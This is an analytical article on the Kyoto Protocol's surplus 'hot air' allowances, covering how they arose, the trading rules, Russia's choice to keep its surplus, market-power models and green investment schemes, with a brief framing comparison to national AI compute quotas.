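# Kyoto Protocol "Hot Air": Surplus National Allowances, Their Sale, and the Lessons for AI Compute Quotas

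## Where the surplus allowances came from

The Kyoto Protocol is an international treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. Governments adopted it in Kyoto, Japan, in December 1997, and it entered into force in February 2005. It set binding limits for industrialised countries and for former communist countries in Europe, first for 2008–2012 (the first commitment period) and later for 2013–2020 (the second). A country that expected to exceed its limit could buy allowances from a country that expected to stay below its own.

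Critics use the term "hot air" for surplus allowances that a country has for reasons other than its climate policy. Most of it belonged to Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours, whose limits were based on their emissions in or around 1990. Their economies then collapsed, and emissions fell with industrial output. By 2012 the unused allowances of all countries came to about 13 billion tonnes, and governments disagreed about whether selling them was legitimate trade or a way around the treaty. A similar question could arise if governments capped the world's computing power for AI and divided the cap into national quotas. Some states would probably not use all of their quota, and others would want to buy the rest.

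### From a target to a stock of allowances

Each country's Kyoto target was a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. For most European Union members the figure was 92%, for Japan and Canada 94%, for Russia and Ukraine 100%. The secretariat of the parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), kept the accounts. The conversion from target to allowances appears in UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount*, from November 2008:

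initial assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

Countries received their allowances as assigned amount units (AAUs), each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, a measure that puts methane and other gases on a common scale with carbon dioxide. *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012), a briefing by the market analysis firm Point Carbon for the campaign group CDM Watch, gives the example of a country that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 1990 and accepted a 10% cut. It would receive 450,000 AAUs, or 90,000 for each of the five years of the first commitment period.

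UN review teams checked the base-year figures. Any adjustment they made had to lower the estimate, so that bad data could not inflate a country's allotment. The allotment stayed fixed for the whole period once the secretariat had recorded it, so a country whose emissions fell kept every allowance it had started with.

Article 17 of the Protocol let countries with emissions targets trade AAUs. A sale moved them from the seller's electronic registry to the buyer's, and a central transaction log checked each transfer. Each sale lowered the seller's permitted emissions and raised the buyer's by the same amount, so the total did not change. To take part, a country needed a recorded assigned amount, a working registry, a national system for estimating emissions and an up-to-date inventory of adequate quality. These requirements concerned only bookkeeping, so a country could qualify regardless of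 why it had allowances to spare.

Compliance was assessed once, at the end, for all five years together. After the review of the 2012 inventories, countries had 100 more days to buy and sell. Each then had to "retire" (move into a special account) one unit for every tonne it had emitted. A country that fell short would lose 1.3 allowances from its next allotment for each excess tonne, would have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and could not sell allowances until the compliance committee restored that right.

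Nearly every country complied. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used the final data, which became available at the end of 2015. They found that only nine of the 36 countries that took full part had emitted more than their targets, and all nine covered the difference with units from abroad. The one late failure was by Ukraine, which missed the November 2015 deadline for retiring its units even though it had about 4 billion AAUs in its holding account, twice what it needed (Carbon Pulse, *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol*).

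### The 1990 baseline

Ukraine is an example of how the surplus arose. Its target of 100% of 1990 emissions gave it about 4.6 billion AAUs for 2008–2012, or some 920 million a year, but it emitted only around 400 million tonnes a year. Its emissions over the period totaled about 2 billion tonnes, or 43% of the allotment, according to government register data reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012*, an article on a January 2016 cabinet resolution. Of the remaining 2.6 billion AAUs, about 600 million went to Ukrainian enterprises and to foreign buyers under bilateral agreements, and about 2 billion remained unused.

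Most of the surplus came from the baseline rather than the lenient target. Had Ukraine accepted the 8% cut that most of Europe took on, it would have received about 4.2 billion AAUs, still 2.2 billion more than it needed. Russia and Ukraine used 1990 as their base year, as most other countries did, but 1990 was close to the peak of Soviet emissions. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) places the high point of the region's carbon dioxide emissions in the late 1980s and the steep fall in the early 1990s. Emissions had therefore been declining for several years when delegates met in Kyoto.

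Other former communist countries did accept cuts on paper, of between 5% and 8%. But five of them obtained base years earlier than 1990, before their output fell. According to Victor and colleagues, four of the five (Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania) had emissions 15% to 17% higher in their base years than in 1990. As a result, Eastern Europe was allowed to emit 3.3% more than in 1990, instead of having to cut emissions by an average of 7%.

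The table gives Point Carbon's estimates of September 2012 for the former communist countries, next to the targets and base years that produced them.

| Country | Target (% of base year) | Base year | Estimated surplus, 2008–2012 (million AAUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 100 | 1990 | 5,873 |
| Ukraine | 100 | 1990 | 2,594 |
| Poland | 94 | 1988 | 752 |
| Romania | 92 | 1989 | 669 |
| Bulgaria | 92 | 1988 | 318 |
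| Hungary | 94 | average of 1985–1987 | 205 |
| Czech Republic | 92 | 1990 | 132 |
| Slovakia | 92 | 1990 | 106 |
| Lithuania | 92 | 1990 | 102 |
| Latvia | 92 | 1990 | 49 |
| Estonia | 92 | 1990 | 40 |
| Croatia | 95 | 1990 | 5 |
| Slovenia | 92 | 1986 | 4 |
| All other countries in surplus | | | 2,293 |
| Total | | | 13,139 |

Russia alone accounts for 45% of the total, and Russia and Ukraine together for 64%. The former communist countries as a group hold 83%.

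Not all of the 13.1 billion is hot air in the strict sense. Point Carbon counted every unit that a country was likely to have left over, including units bought from abroad and the spare allowances of companies in the EU's carbon market. This helps explain why Japan, the largest source of demand for AAUs, is listed with a surplus of 430 million. Climate policy may account for some of the surplus in the United Kingdom (514 million) and Germany (489 million). The term "hot air" fits the Russian and Ukrainian surpluses much better.

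### What negotiators knew in 1997

The surplus was foreseeable. *The Kyoto Protocol Carbon Bubble* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 1998) gave an early version of the same estimate in October 1998, ten months after the Kyoto conference, but the data behind it was older. The UNFCCC secretariat had circulated Russia's official 1990 emissions in October 1997, weeks before the delegates met. Ukraine's case is odder because governments granted it 100% of an emissions figure that it had not reported. It had not yet submitted any official inventory when they adopted the Protocol.

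Nobody could know how fast the Russian and Ukrainian economies would recover. Victor and colleagues ran six energy scenarios out to 2012 and compared each with the Kyoto limits, counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. With fast growth and heavy use of coal, the two countries' combined surplus shrank to 12 million tonnes of carbon (44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide). In the central scenario, which expert reviewers thought most likely, it reached 1,117 million tonnes of carbon (4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide). The surplus did not vanish before 2008 in any scenario.

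Other forecasters also found a large surplus. A 1999 projection by the US Energy Information Administration, which Victor and colleagues cite, implied a surplus of about 5.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for the whole former Soviet Union. That was more than the agency had projected earlier, because the recession had been longer and deeper than expected and the recovery relied more on natural gas than on coal.

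Even the central scenario proved too low. Point Carbon's 2012 figure for Russia and Ukraine is 8.5 billion, about double. The gap is partly because the later figure includes methane and other gases. It is also partly because Victor and colleagues had no separate projections for the two countries, so they split the former Soviet total by 1990 shares and projected that each would leave about 27% of its allotment unused. Ukraine actually left 57% unused before sales.

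So negotiators could have known that there would be a surplus and roughly how large it would be, though not that it would exceed the projected range. Why did they accept it?

Money is one reason. At prices between $20 and $150 per tonne of carbon, Victor and colleagues valued the central estimate of the surplus at $22 billion to $170 billion over five years. The upper end is $34 billion a year, at a time when Russia earned about $10 billion a year from natural gas exports. Free trade in allowances would give Russia and Ukraine an income from a treaty that otherwise offered them little.

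The likely buyers also stood to benefit from a large supply. In March 1998 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers forecast a permit price of only $14 to $23 per tonne of carbon, which critics thought depended on implausibly efficient permit markets. A few months later the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Iceland joined Russia in a common paper on trading rules. Victor and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the main advocates of trading, including Russia and the United States, opposed any requirement to spend the revenue on particular purposes. The European Union opposed any sale of the surplus because it feared that sales would undermine the goal of reducing emissions.

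On this reading, negotiators accepted the surplus to get a wider treaty. It gave two large emitters their only reason to join, and it made stricter targets affordable for countries that planned to buy allowances. The reading fits countries' interests and positions in 1998 well, but it is inferred from those, not from a record of what delegates said in Kyoto.

### What a sale does to emissions

In a simple example, countries A and B each hold 100 allowances. A's economy has collapsed and it emits 60. B would emit 120 if it did nothing. Without trade, B must cut 20, and the two together emit 160. If B instead buys 20 allowances from A, it cuts nothing and the two together emit 180.

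Both totals are below the joint cap of 200. Defenders of the sale compare 180 with 200 and conclude that everyone has kept the agreement. Critics compare 180 with 160 and conclude that the sale added 20 tonnes of emissions. Persson and Azar (2003), in *The cost of meeting the Kyoto Protocol*, side with the critics on this point, arguing that trade in permits that match no real reduction brings no climate benefit. The two sides disagree about whether to judge the sale against the cap or against what would probably have happened without it.

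Carry-over, the right to keep unused allowances for a later period, complicates the critics' comparison. Suppose that in the next period A and B trade freely, and that together they receive 150 allowances and would emit 200 without a limit.

| | Emissions, period 1 | Carried over | Emissions, period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale in period 1, unused allowances expire | 160 | 0 | 150 | 310 |
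| B buys 20, unused allowances expire | 180 | 0 | 150 | 330 |
| No sale in period 1, carry-over | 160 | 40 | 190 | 350 |
| B buys 20, carry-over | 180 | 20 | 170 | 350 |

If unused allowances expire, the sale permanently adds 20 tonnes of emissions. If they carry over, the sale adds nothing in the long run, because any allowance that B does not buy today can be used to emit a tonne later. The sale only makes those emissions happen sooner. Carry-over itself causes the increase, raising the total to 350 tonnes, from 310 without the sale or 330 with it.

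This result depends on the later cap being tight. Suppose A and B would emit only 140 tonnes in the second period. The carried-over allowances then go unused, and the early sale again causes a lasting increase in total emissions, from 300 tonnes to 320. In 2012, Point Carbon forecast that the second period would have more allowances than emissions even before any carry-over. Under those conditions, an unsold allowance would do little to raise emissions, at least until a later period with stricter targets.

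Kyoto's original rules let countries carry over unused AAUs, though governments later tightened those rules at a conference in Doha. Victor and colleagues doubted that sellers would carry over many, because targets were due for renegotiation every five years and a government that arrived at the talks with a large surplus could expect to lose it. They predicted that Russia and Ukraine would sell while they could, but Russia kept its surplus.

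### Two limits on sales

Negotiators placed two limits on the trade. One applied to buyers. Article 17 required that trading be "supplemental" to domestic action, so a country was not supposed to meet its target solely by purchase. The EU wanted to restrict how far countries could rely on trading, and a numerical ceiling would have directly capped demand for hot air, but governments did not set one. The 2008 UNFCCC manual describes domestic action as a significant proportion of a country's effort, and a footnote adds that governments had not quantified this. The manual also states that a country could acquire an unlimited number of units. A draft decision of December 2011, UNFCCC (2011), repeats the principle in almost the same words, still without a figure. Buyers had to explain in their periodic reports how their purchases supplemented domestic action, but without a threshold, reviewers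 had little to test.

The other limit, the commitment period reserve, bound the seller and did come with a formula. Under the trading rules that governments adopted in Montreal in 2005 (UNFCCC decision 11/CMP.1), every country had to keep a minimum number of units in its registry:

reserve = the lower of (90% of the assigned amount) and (5 × emissions in the latest reviewed inventory)

A country could not make a transfer that took its holdings below this level. The rule was meant to stop governments from selling allowances they would later need. It did nothing to limit hot air, because the inventory test let a country with a shrunken economy sell every allowance it did not need. In the example, A must keep the lower of 90 and 60, so it may sell its entire surplus of 40.

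Ukraine's figures give the same result. Ninety percent of its assigned amount was about 4.1 billion AAUs, and five times its annual emissions was about 2 billion. Ukraine had to hold only the lower figure in reserve, which left 2.6 billion free for sale. Under the 90% test alone, it could have sold only about 460 million. The 2008 manual notes that the inventory test would give the lower number for some countries, "notably economies in transition". The reserve also did not apply to Joint Implementation credits (surplus allowances converted into project credits) if an international committee had supervised their verification.

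A UNFCCC negotiating text from 2000 included a stricter approach, describing emissions trading as a way for a country to transfer allowances that it had freed in achieving its own commitment. Under that principle, a seller would have had to show what it had done to free them. The passage was in square brackets, which usually mark wording that has not been agreed, and the 2005 trading rules contain no such condition. Buyers who wanted sellers to do something for the climate had to write it into each contract, as a promise to spend the proceeds on green investment.

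### The loss of the largest buyer

In 1997 the United States looked like the obvious buyer for the surplus. It had accepted a 7% cut while its emissions were rising, and forecasters expected it to need more allowances than any other country. In the central scenario of Victor and colleagues, North America would exceed its limits by 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2008–2012, about two thirds of a total shortfall of almost 10 billion. Western Europe would exceed its limits by 2.7 billion tonnes, and Japan, Australia and New Zealand together by 0.5 billion. The 4.1 billion tonnes of surplus from Russia and Ukraine would have covered less than half of the shortfall, so the buyers would still have had to cut emissions at home or pay for cuts elsewhere.

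In March 2001 the George W. Bush administration announced that the United States would not ratify the treaty. Without North America, the shortfall in the central scenario drops to about 3.2 billion tonnes. Canada stayed in for another decade, and Point Carbon later estimated its shortfall at 0.5 billion tonnes, which brings the total to 3.7 billion. That is less than the combined surplus of Russia and Ukraine, even without sales from Poland or Romania. The high-growth scenarios would still have left a shortage, but the actual surplus was larger than the central scenario projected.

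Persson and Azar reached a similar conclusion with a model of energy costs. They expected the permit price to drop substantially after the American withdrawal, and found that the remaining countries could meet their joint target without the United States. Countries that can meet a joint target by trading surplus allowances have little need to cut emissions, unless the sellers hold allowances back. Persson and Azar noted that Russia and Ukraine could dominate the market and push the price up. In an earlier model by MacCracken and colleagues, which still included the United States, such a cartel raised the price from $73 to $105 per tonne of carbon but increased the sellers' profits by only 10%.

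Demand kept shrinking as Canada left the treaty in late 2011 and the economic crisis lowered emissions in Europe. By September 2012, Point Carbon could find only 11.5 million tonnes of unmet need among the remaining countries, nearly all of it in Switzerland and Iceland. Buyers had contracted for 314 million AAUs in 56 deals by then, and 13.1 billion were left over.

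## Russia: the largest surplus, held and not sold

After the United States left, economists expected Russia to sell perhaps a third or a half of its surplus and hold back the rest to keep the price up. Russia actually transferred about 5%. The rest was still in its registry when trading for the first commitment period ended in November 2015.

### How much left the registry

The usual figure for Russia's surplus, 6 billion AAUs, is somewhat too high. UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation* (2016) lists an assigned amount of 16.617 billion and emissions of 11.188 billion tonnes for 2008–2012, which leaves 5.430 billion. UNFCCC's *Total quantities of Kyoto Protocol units by account type* shows 16.356 billion AAUs in the registry at the end of 2014, so Russia had sold or converted 261 million. It had cancelled another 27 million to cover net emissions from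 land use. UNFCCC's *Report on the individual review of the report upon expiration* (2016) lists the remaining 5.142 billion as unused.

So Russia can have sold at most 261 million AAUs directly to other governments, and it probably sold few or none. AAUs also left the accounts when Russia converted them into emission reduction units (ERUs), the credits for emission-cutting projects under Joint Implementation. Vsevolod Gavrilov of Sberbank, the state-owned bank that administered the projects, explained in The Moscow Times' *Russia to Issue 100 Million Carbon Credits* (2012) that a Russian decree of September 2011 limited the release of AAUs to 300 million. Conversions within that limit could account for all 261 million. The registry's total at the end of 2017, given in UNFCCC's later report, is identical to the total at the end of 2014, so there was no last-minute sale either.

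The trading rules allowed Russia to sell units. It became eligible to trade in June 2008, according to UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2015). The Russian Federation's *Report upon expiration of the additional period for fulfilling commitments* (2015) gives its required reserve as 11.49 billion units, which left about 5.1 billion of the original allotment free for sale. Other countries with the same kind of surplus disposed of much more of theirs, as the table (calculated from UNFCCC's 2015 accounts) shows.

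| Country | Surplus, 2008–2012 (million AAUs) | Net reduction in AAUs by end of 2014 (million) | Share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,430 | 261 | 5% |
| Ukraine | 2,605 | 604 | 23% |
| Hungary | 206 | 47 | 23% |
| Czech Republic | 213 | 210 | 99% |

The reductions include project credits as well as direct sales. The Hungarian and Czech figures are rougher than the other two because company trades in the EU's carbon market also moved AAUs across borders.

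### A dominant seller whose goods cost nothing

A country with hot air pays nothing to produce what it sells. Its difficulty is that the price falls as it sells more. Suppose that buyers would take 1,000 million tonnes if allowances were free, and 50 million fewer for every euro on the price:

quantity bought (millions) = 1,000 − 50 × price in euros

A seller that offers 5 billion allowances in this market drives the price to zero and earns nothing. If it has no rivals, it does best by selling 500 million at €10, which earns €5 billion. At that point, raising the price by 1% would reduce its sales by 1%, so it cannot earn more by changing the price.

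Now let other countries sell 400 million allowances at whatever price they can get.

| Dominant seller's sales (millions) | Price, no rivals | Revenue, no rivals | Price, rivals sell 400 million | Revenue, rivals sell 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €18 | €1.8 billion | €10 | €1.0 billion |
| 300 | €14 | €4.2 billion | €6 | €1.8 billion |
| 500 | €10 | €5.0 billion | €2 | €1.0 billion |
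| 700 | €6 | €4.2 billion | €0 | €0 |
| 1,000 or more | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The dominant seller's best choice drops to selling 300 million allowances at €6 each, for €1.8 billion. Its rivals earn more, €2.4 billion, because they sell all their allowances while it withholds some to support the price for everyone. The most it can earn falls quickly as rivals supply more. If they supply R million allowances, its maximum revenue in millions of euros is (1,000 − R)² / 200, which is €200 million when R is 800 and zero when R is 1,000.

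Carry-over gives a further reason to hold back. A seller with no rivals that values a saved allowance at €4 in today's money should sell only 400 million, at €12 each. It should sell none only if it values a saved allowance at €20 or more, or at €12 or more when rivals supply 400 million. Market power can therefore explain why a country would sell a small part of its surplus, but explaining sales near zero also requires either an expectation of high later prices or rivals who meet nearly all the demand.

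In the example without rivals, holding back allowances also raises the price from zero to €10, so buyers cut 500 million tonnes of emissions instead of none.

### What the models predicted

A government can limit sales only if it keeps control of the allowances. Klepper and Peterson, in *Trading Hot Air*, examined this with a model of the world economy at the Kiel Institute for World Economics. They treated the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe as one seller with hot air of 465 million tonnes of carbon in 2010 (1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide), and left out project credits from developing countries and the carry-over of allowances. They compared ways of handing out the allowances and asked what the seller would do to maximize either its revenue or the welfare of its whole economy. Their results without the United States were as follows.

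| Who sells | Aim | Share of hot air sold | Price per tonne of carbon | Price per tonne of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State sells abroad, domestic emitters get permits free | Welfare | 30% | $19.55 | $5.33 |
| State sells abroad, domestic emitters get permits free | Revenue | 25% | $25.62 | $6.99 |
| State charges domestic and foreign emitters the same price | Welfare | 35% | $7.68 | $2.09 |
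| State charges domestic and foreign emitters the same price | Revenue | 0% | $31.14 | $8.49 |
| Firms receive all permits and compete | None | No restriction | $0 | $0 |

The 0% in the table assumes a policy that Russia never adopted, so it is not a forecast of what Russia did. Under that policy, the state would have charged its own factories and power stations the full permit price, and exported the 105 million tonnes of carbon a year freed by the resulting emission cuts.

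If firms received the permits and competed to sell them, the price fell to zero and world emissions were 8.20 billion tonnes of carbon, the same as with no treaty. If states sold the permits with welfare as their aim, emissions fell to 8.16 billion tonnes, a cut of 0.5%. With the same kind of selling and the United States in the treaty, emissions were 8.02 billion tonnes. Böhringer and Löschel (2001), in *Market Power in International Emission Trading*, likewise found that only the sellers' market power kept Kyoto from amounting to business as usual after the American withdrawal. The published version, *Market Power and Hot Air in International Emissions Trading* (Böhringer and Löschel, 2003), also estimated the effect of compensating sellers as a way around the problem.

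Other models gave broadly similar shares. In those that Klepper and Peterson surveyed, the best level of sales without the United States was between 30% and 60% of the hot air. *Russia's Role in the Kyoto Protocol* (Bernard, Paltsev and colleagues, 2003) summarised earlier studies as finding that Russia and Ukraine should sell about half, at $20 to $57 per tonne of carbon ($5 to $16 per tonne of carbon dioxide).

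Bernard and colleagues added the effect on Russia's oil and gas exports. When Russia withholds permits, buyers have to burn less fuel, and Russia's fuel exports fall in volume and value. With the United States in the treaty, this loss cancelled much of the gain from a higher permit price. Compared with no trading, free competition was worth $389 billion to Russia by 2040, and the best strategy of restraint and carry-over was worth $411 billion. Without the United States, the figures were $147 billion and $267 billion. The American withdrawal therefore made permits less valuable but raised Russia's gain from restraint and carry-over from $22 billion to $120 billion.

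These sums depend on strong assumptions. Russia and Ukraine act as a single seller, the Kyoto targets stay in force unchanged until 2040, and the discount rate is 5%. Russian growth uses up most of the hot air, which shrinks from 186 million tonnes of carbon in 2010 to 41 million in 2020. Under those conditions allowances become scarce later, so saving them makes sense. Bernard and colleagues pointed out that a country without market power would also save allowances if it expected the price to rise faster than the discount rate. Unsold allowances would therefore not prove that Russia was acting as a monopolist.

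The forecast closest to Russia's actual behaviour came from a model by Manne and Richels that looked ahead to 2020. According to Klepper and Peterson, in that model the region carried over more than 90% of its hot air if the United States stayed out. Klepper and Peterson set this result aside because they doubted that governments would plan permit sales over more than a decade.

The EU opened a carbon market for companies in 2005. A later study, *Hot Air for Sale* (Böhringer, Moslener and Sturm, 2006), found that Russia could profit by joining this market and charging companies there a different price from governments in the Kyoto market. More hot air would then reach buyers, with some harm to the climate. Russia never joined, and its allowances could reach European companies only as project credits.

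### The forecasts and the outcome

For the region as a whole, the forecast volumes were fairly close to the actual ones. According to UNFCCC accounts, the 13 former communist countries with Kyoto limits had sold or converted a net total of about 1.9 billion AAUs by the end of 2014, or 18% of their combined surplus of 10.4 billion. Klepper and Peterson's figures for a state that sells abroad and leaves domestic emitters alone imply sales of 2.1 to 2.5 billion over five years.

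The forecasts were less accurate about who would sell. In one forecast that Klepper and Peterson cite, the former Soviet Union leads the market and sells 35% of its hot air, while Eastern Europe follows and sells all of its own. Russia and Ukraine together actually sold 11% of theirs, and the other 11 countries sold about 41%. Russia accounts for most of the gap between 11% and the predicted 35%.

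The forecasts' larger error was to overestimate demand. The countries whose emissions exceeded their assigned amounts had a combined shortfall of only 866 million tonnes for 2008–2012, before any credit for forests, and more than half of it was Japan's. The supply of competing credits was also larger than expected. By the end of 2014, countries with Kyoto limits held 1,275 million credits from Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) projects in developing countries. Klepper and Peterson had left the CDM out. Bernard and colleagues had included it, but their central formula yields about 820 million credits over five years at a price of $20 per tonne of carbon.

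CDM credits alone could thus have covered the whole shortfall. In the example above, this is the case where rivals supply the full 1,000 million and the dominant seller can no longer keep the price up by withholding units. This also weakens the prediction that buyers would have to cut emissions if Russia held back its AAUs. The countries with limits emitted 19% less than their combined allotment, and those that fell short had plenty of other units to buy, so Russia's unsold AAUs probably did little to reduce emissions during the period.

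### The ratification bargain

Russia would have no allowances to sell until the Protocol took effect, which required ratification by countries with 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Bernard and colleagues put the United States' share at almost 34% and Russia's at 16.4%. By May 2003, Europe and Japan had ratified, and Russia's ratification was both necessary and sufficient to bring the Protocol into force.

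Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov said in 2002 that Russia would ratify the protocol in the very near future, but it did so only in late 2004. Bernard and colleagues, writing in 2003, expected money and foreign policy to decide the matter and environmental motives to count for little. The powerful energy lobby worried about lower fuel prices, and wanted investment in the energy sector more than payments to the government for hot air. The researchers thought Russia was unlikely to hurry unless it could secure buyers or investors.

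Accounts differ on why Russia ratified the protocol. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, hold that it did so only after securing extra political incentives from abroad, notably from the EU. The best known of these was European support for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. openDemocracy's *Climate policy according to Gazprom* treats that as secondary and argues that Gazprom, the state gas company, backed the treaty because it expected to profit from selling unused credits.

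Expected profits may well have mattered in 2004, when officials in Moscow hoped for $6 billion to $9 billion of investment, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group. The article on Gazprom also cites an estimate that Russia gained about $10 billion a year from emissions trading, joint projects and foreign investment, but trading cannot have contributed much of that. Russia sold or converted 261 million AAUs, which would have had to fetch about $190 each to bring in $50 billion over five years. In early 2012, project credits were worth about €5. Doubts about the promised income help explain why Russia also wanted something more certain from the EU.

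Russia's leverage in the ratification bargain came from its power to block the treaty. It gave up that power by ratifying, more than three years before it could trade allowances, so the bargain does not explain why it later kept them.

### Why Russia held on

Shortly before the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the Kremlin adviser Alexander Bedritsky said that Russia would carry its unused quotas over to a new agreement and that he knew of no plans to sell them, as The Moscow Times reported in *Moscow Aims to Carry Over Balance of Emissions Rights*. Russia was also offering to cut emissions by up to 25% from 1990. Since its emissions in 2008–2012 averaged 33% below 1990, that target would have created another surplus of about 250 million tonnes a year. The saved AAUs would have given Russia room for growth and something to trade away in the negotiations. PBL's *Hot air not necessarily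 an obstacle for Copenhagen*, a note from the Dutch environment agency, lists three possible solutions to the surplus: limited Russian sales at a good price, deeper cuts by rich countries, and a stricter Russian target with a reserve for national use.

Later events fit this explanation badly. *Russia Intransigent on Kyoto Protocol Extension* (Oliphant, 2011) quotes Russia's chief climate negotiator, Oleg Shamanov, as saying in November 2011 "We will never sign Kyoto 2", because it would not cover every country. A government that was saving allowances for the next period would not normally refuse a target for that period, since without one it has no emissions to set them against. Supporters of the treaty complained that Russia had locked itself out of a lucrative market. Russia objected to the outcome of the Doha conference of 2012. According to the Fridtjof Nansen Institute, a Norwegian research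 centre, governments there removed the former communist countries' headroom for emission growth and barred them from using carried-over units to compensate. But Russia did not ask to carry over any units in its closing report of December 2015. Saving was probably its real policy in 2009, when it hoped for a broader treaty, but that treaty never came in the form Russia wanted.

Russia may also have been trying to keep prices up. The best evidence is Gavrilov's comment on the 300 million limit in February 2012 that "We are not interested in reducing prices". The worry was reasonable. The Moscow Times (2012) reported in March that the price of ERUs had plunged as new credits surged into a market already weakened by Europe's debt crisis, when Russia had issued only about 50 million. Control also lay with the state, as a strategy of restraint would require. In 1999 the energy ministry had proposed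 that the federal government manage permits and keep enterprises out of the international market, much like the state seller in Klepper and Peterson's model. However, the limit governed project credits at a late stage, and Gavrilov was speaking for a bank. If Russia was holding back supply to support prices, it would also have had reason to make modest direct sales, especially while smaller countries were finding buyers.

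Russian policy was not consistent either. The Moscow Times' *Sberbank to Sell Spare Emission Allowances* reported, citing Point Carbon and an official's e-mail, that the government had asked Sberbank to start selling AAUs. It said Russia might have 1.13 billion a year to spare. If the report was accurate, at least part of the government wanted to sell. The registry totals show that no large sale followed.

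Administrative weakness accounts for some of the delay. Between 1996 and 2000 the federal climate programme received only 3% to 4% of the money it needed, according to Bernard and colleagues. In *Money for Emissions*, the Moscow lawyers Zabrodin and Tonkova complained that Russia had taken five years to ratify and four more to build a system for carrying out projects, and that the first version did not work at all in practice. A new procedure followed in October 2009. But their complaint concerns projects, which need individual approval, whereas a direct sale of AAUs needed only a contract and a transfer between registries. Russia had met the UN's conditions for that in 2008, so weak institutions can explain the late start better than they can explain seven years without a sizeable sale.

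The shortage of buyers explains most of the unsold volume. In 2003 Bernard and colleagues saw signs that the EU, Canada and Japan might refuse to buy hot air. By September 2012 governments had contracted 314 million AAUs, less than 6% of Russia's surplus, so Russia would have had about 5 billion allowances left even if it had won every contract. It won few or none, but weak demand does not explain that. Its early decision to save allowances and its later preference for project credits, which brought investment to Russian companies, seem to have mattered more.

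Because demand was so small, Russia lost much less money by keeping its surplus than one would think from the headline figures. Oliphant (2012) put the value of some 6 billion saved tonnes at €30 billion, or €5 each. At that price, all 314 million contracted AAUs would have brought in about €1.6 billion. Russia could not have sold the rest at €5, and probably not at any price.

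## Hungary and the Czech Republic: sales tied to green investment

While Russia kept its surplus, smaller countries found buyers by promising to spend the proceeds on cutting emissions or on related measures. This arrangement became known as a green investment scheme (GIS). Hungary announced the first such sale in September 2008. The Czech Republic began selling in 2009 and had sold almost 86 million AAUs by the end of 2010.

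### A Russian proposal

The idea of tying sales to green investment came from several Russian officials. At the climate conference in The Hague in November 2000, the head of the Russian delegation said that his country would consider the "targeted use of revenues", according to *The Kyoto-Marrakech System*, a paper from Imperial College London. The Russian energy and economy ministries supported the plan because the money would probably be spent on making the country's energy and industrial sectors more efficient.

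In 2002 Tangen and colleagues, a team of Russian, Japanese, Canadian and European researchers, turned the idea into a design for a scheme that could pay for anything from better emissions statistics to very large industrial projects. They advised Russia to put a single ministry or commission in charge, because Russian institutions had coped badly even with a pilot phase of foreign climate projects. Moe, Tangen and colleagues (2003), in *Emissions Trading and Green Investments in Russia*, thought a scheme could bring real environmental benefits. Korppoo (2003), in *Forging alliance with Russia*, blamed Russia's weak institutions and slow ratification for its failure to start one.

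Sellers also had a commercial reason to like the idea, because having to find projects first would slow their sales and support the price. *The Kyoto-Marrakech System* adds that Russia needed sales controls that would bind Ukraine, its main competitor, just as tightly.

### How a scheme works

Because Kyoto set no conditions on how sellers spent the money, each seller could design its own scheme and each buyer could decide what to accept. Qiao (2008), in *Green Investment Scheme (GIS)*, warned that without such conditions, no rule protected the promised environmental benefits. The World Bank's *Options for Designing a Green Investment Scheme under the Kyoto Protocol* (2006) describes how Ukraine could design a scheme, but the steps apply to any seller.

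A scheme starts with a purchase agreement that fixes the number of AAUs, the price, and the delivery and payment dates. The agreement also sets out how the seller must use the money and report on it, and what happens if either side defaults. *Green investment schemes* (Sharmina, Tuerk and colleagues, 2009) surveyed schemes in Central and Eastern Europe and found that most gave buyers a list of projects but did not promise a number of tonnes of emission cuts. A seller could therefore honour the contract in full and still cut emissions very little.

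The seller then pays the proceeds into an earmarked account. Many buyers preferred a fund outside the state budget, so that the money would not mix with other revenue. The World Bank nevertheless advised Ukraine to keep the money in a special part of its budget, because the country was trying to bring scattered public funds back under central control. The drawback was that Ukraine budgeted one year at a time, and shortages of money had already left some of its longer programmes late or unfinished.

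Next, someone has to choose the projects. The World Bank recommended a supervisory board to set priorities, with optional seats for buyers, and a separate management unit to run the scheme from day to day. The managers can assess large projects one by one or run a programme that gives standard grants to thousands of households. A programme costs less to administer per project, which matters when each project is a single house.

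Financial auditors check that the grants reached the agreed projects, and technical inspectors check how much the projects reduced emissions. Sharmina and colleagues recommended standard calculations backed by random checks, because the full procedures for Kyoto project credits would cost too much for small building works.

If the seller breaks its commitments, the buyer can withhold any payment still due and claim money back under the contract's default terms. Guarantees, insurance, and an escrow account that pays the seller only after it reaches agreed milestones give the buyer further protection.

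These remedies weaken as the deal proceeds. The World Bank favoured contracts in which Ukraine would deliver AAUs in instalments and receive each payment after making a delivery and doing some of the promised spending. Ukraine would still deliver the last AAUs before it had finished the projects. The buyer also has limited reason to pursue a claim, because the AAUs count towards its target whether or not the seller completes the projects. It does risk losing the support of taxpayers who expected their money to help the climate.

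### What one allowance pays for

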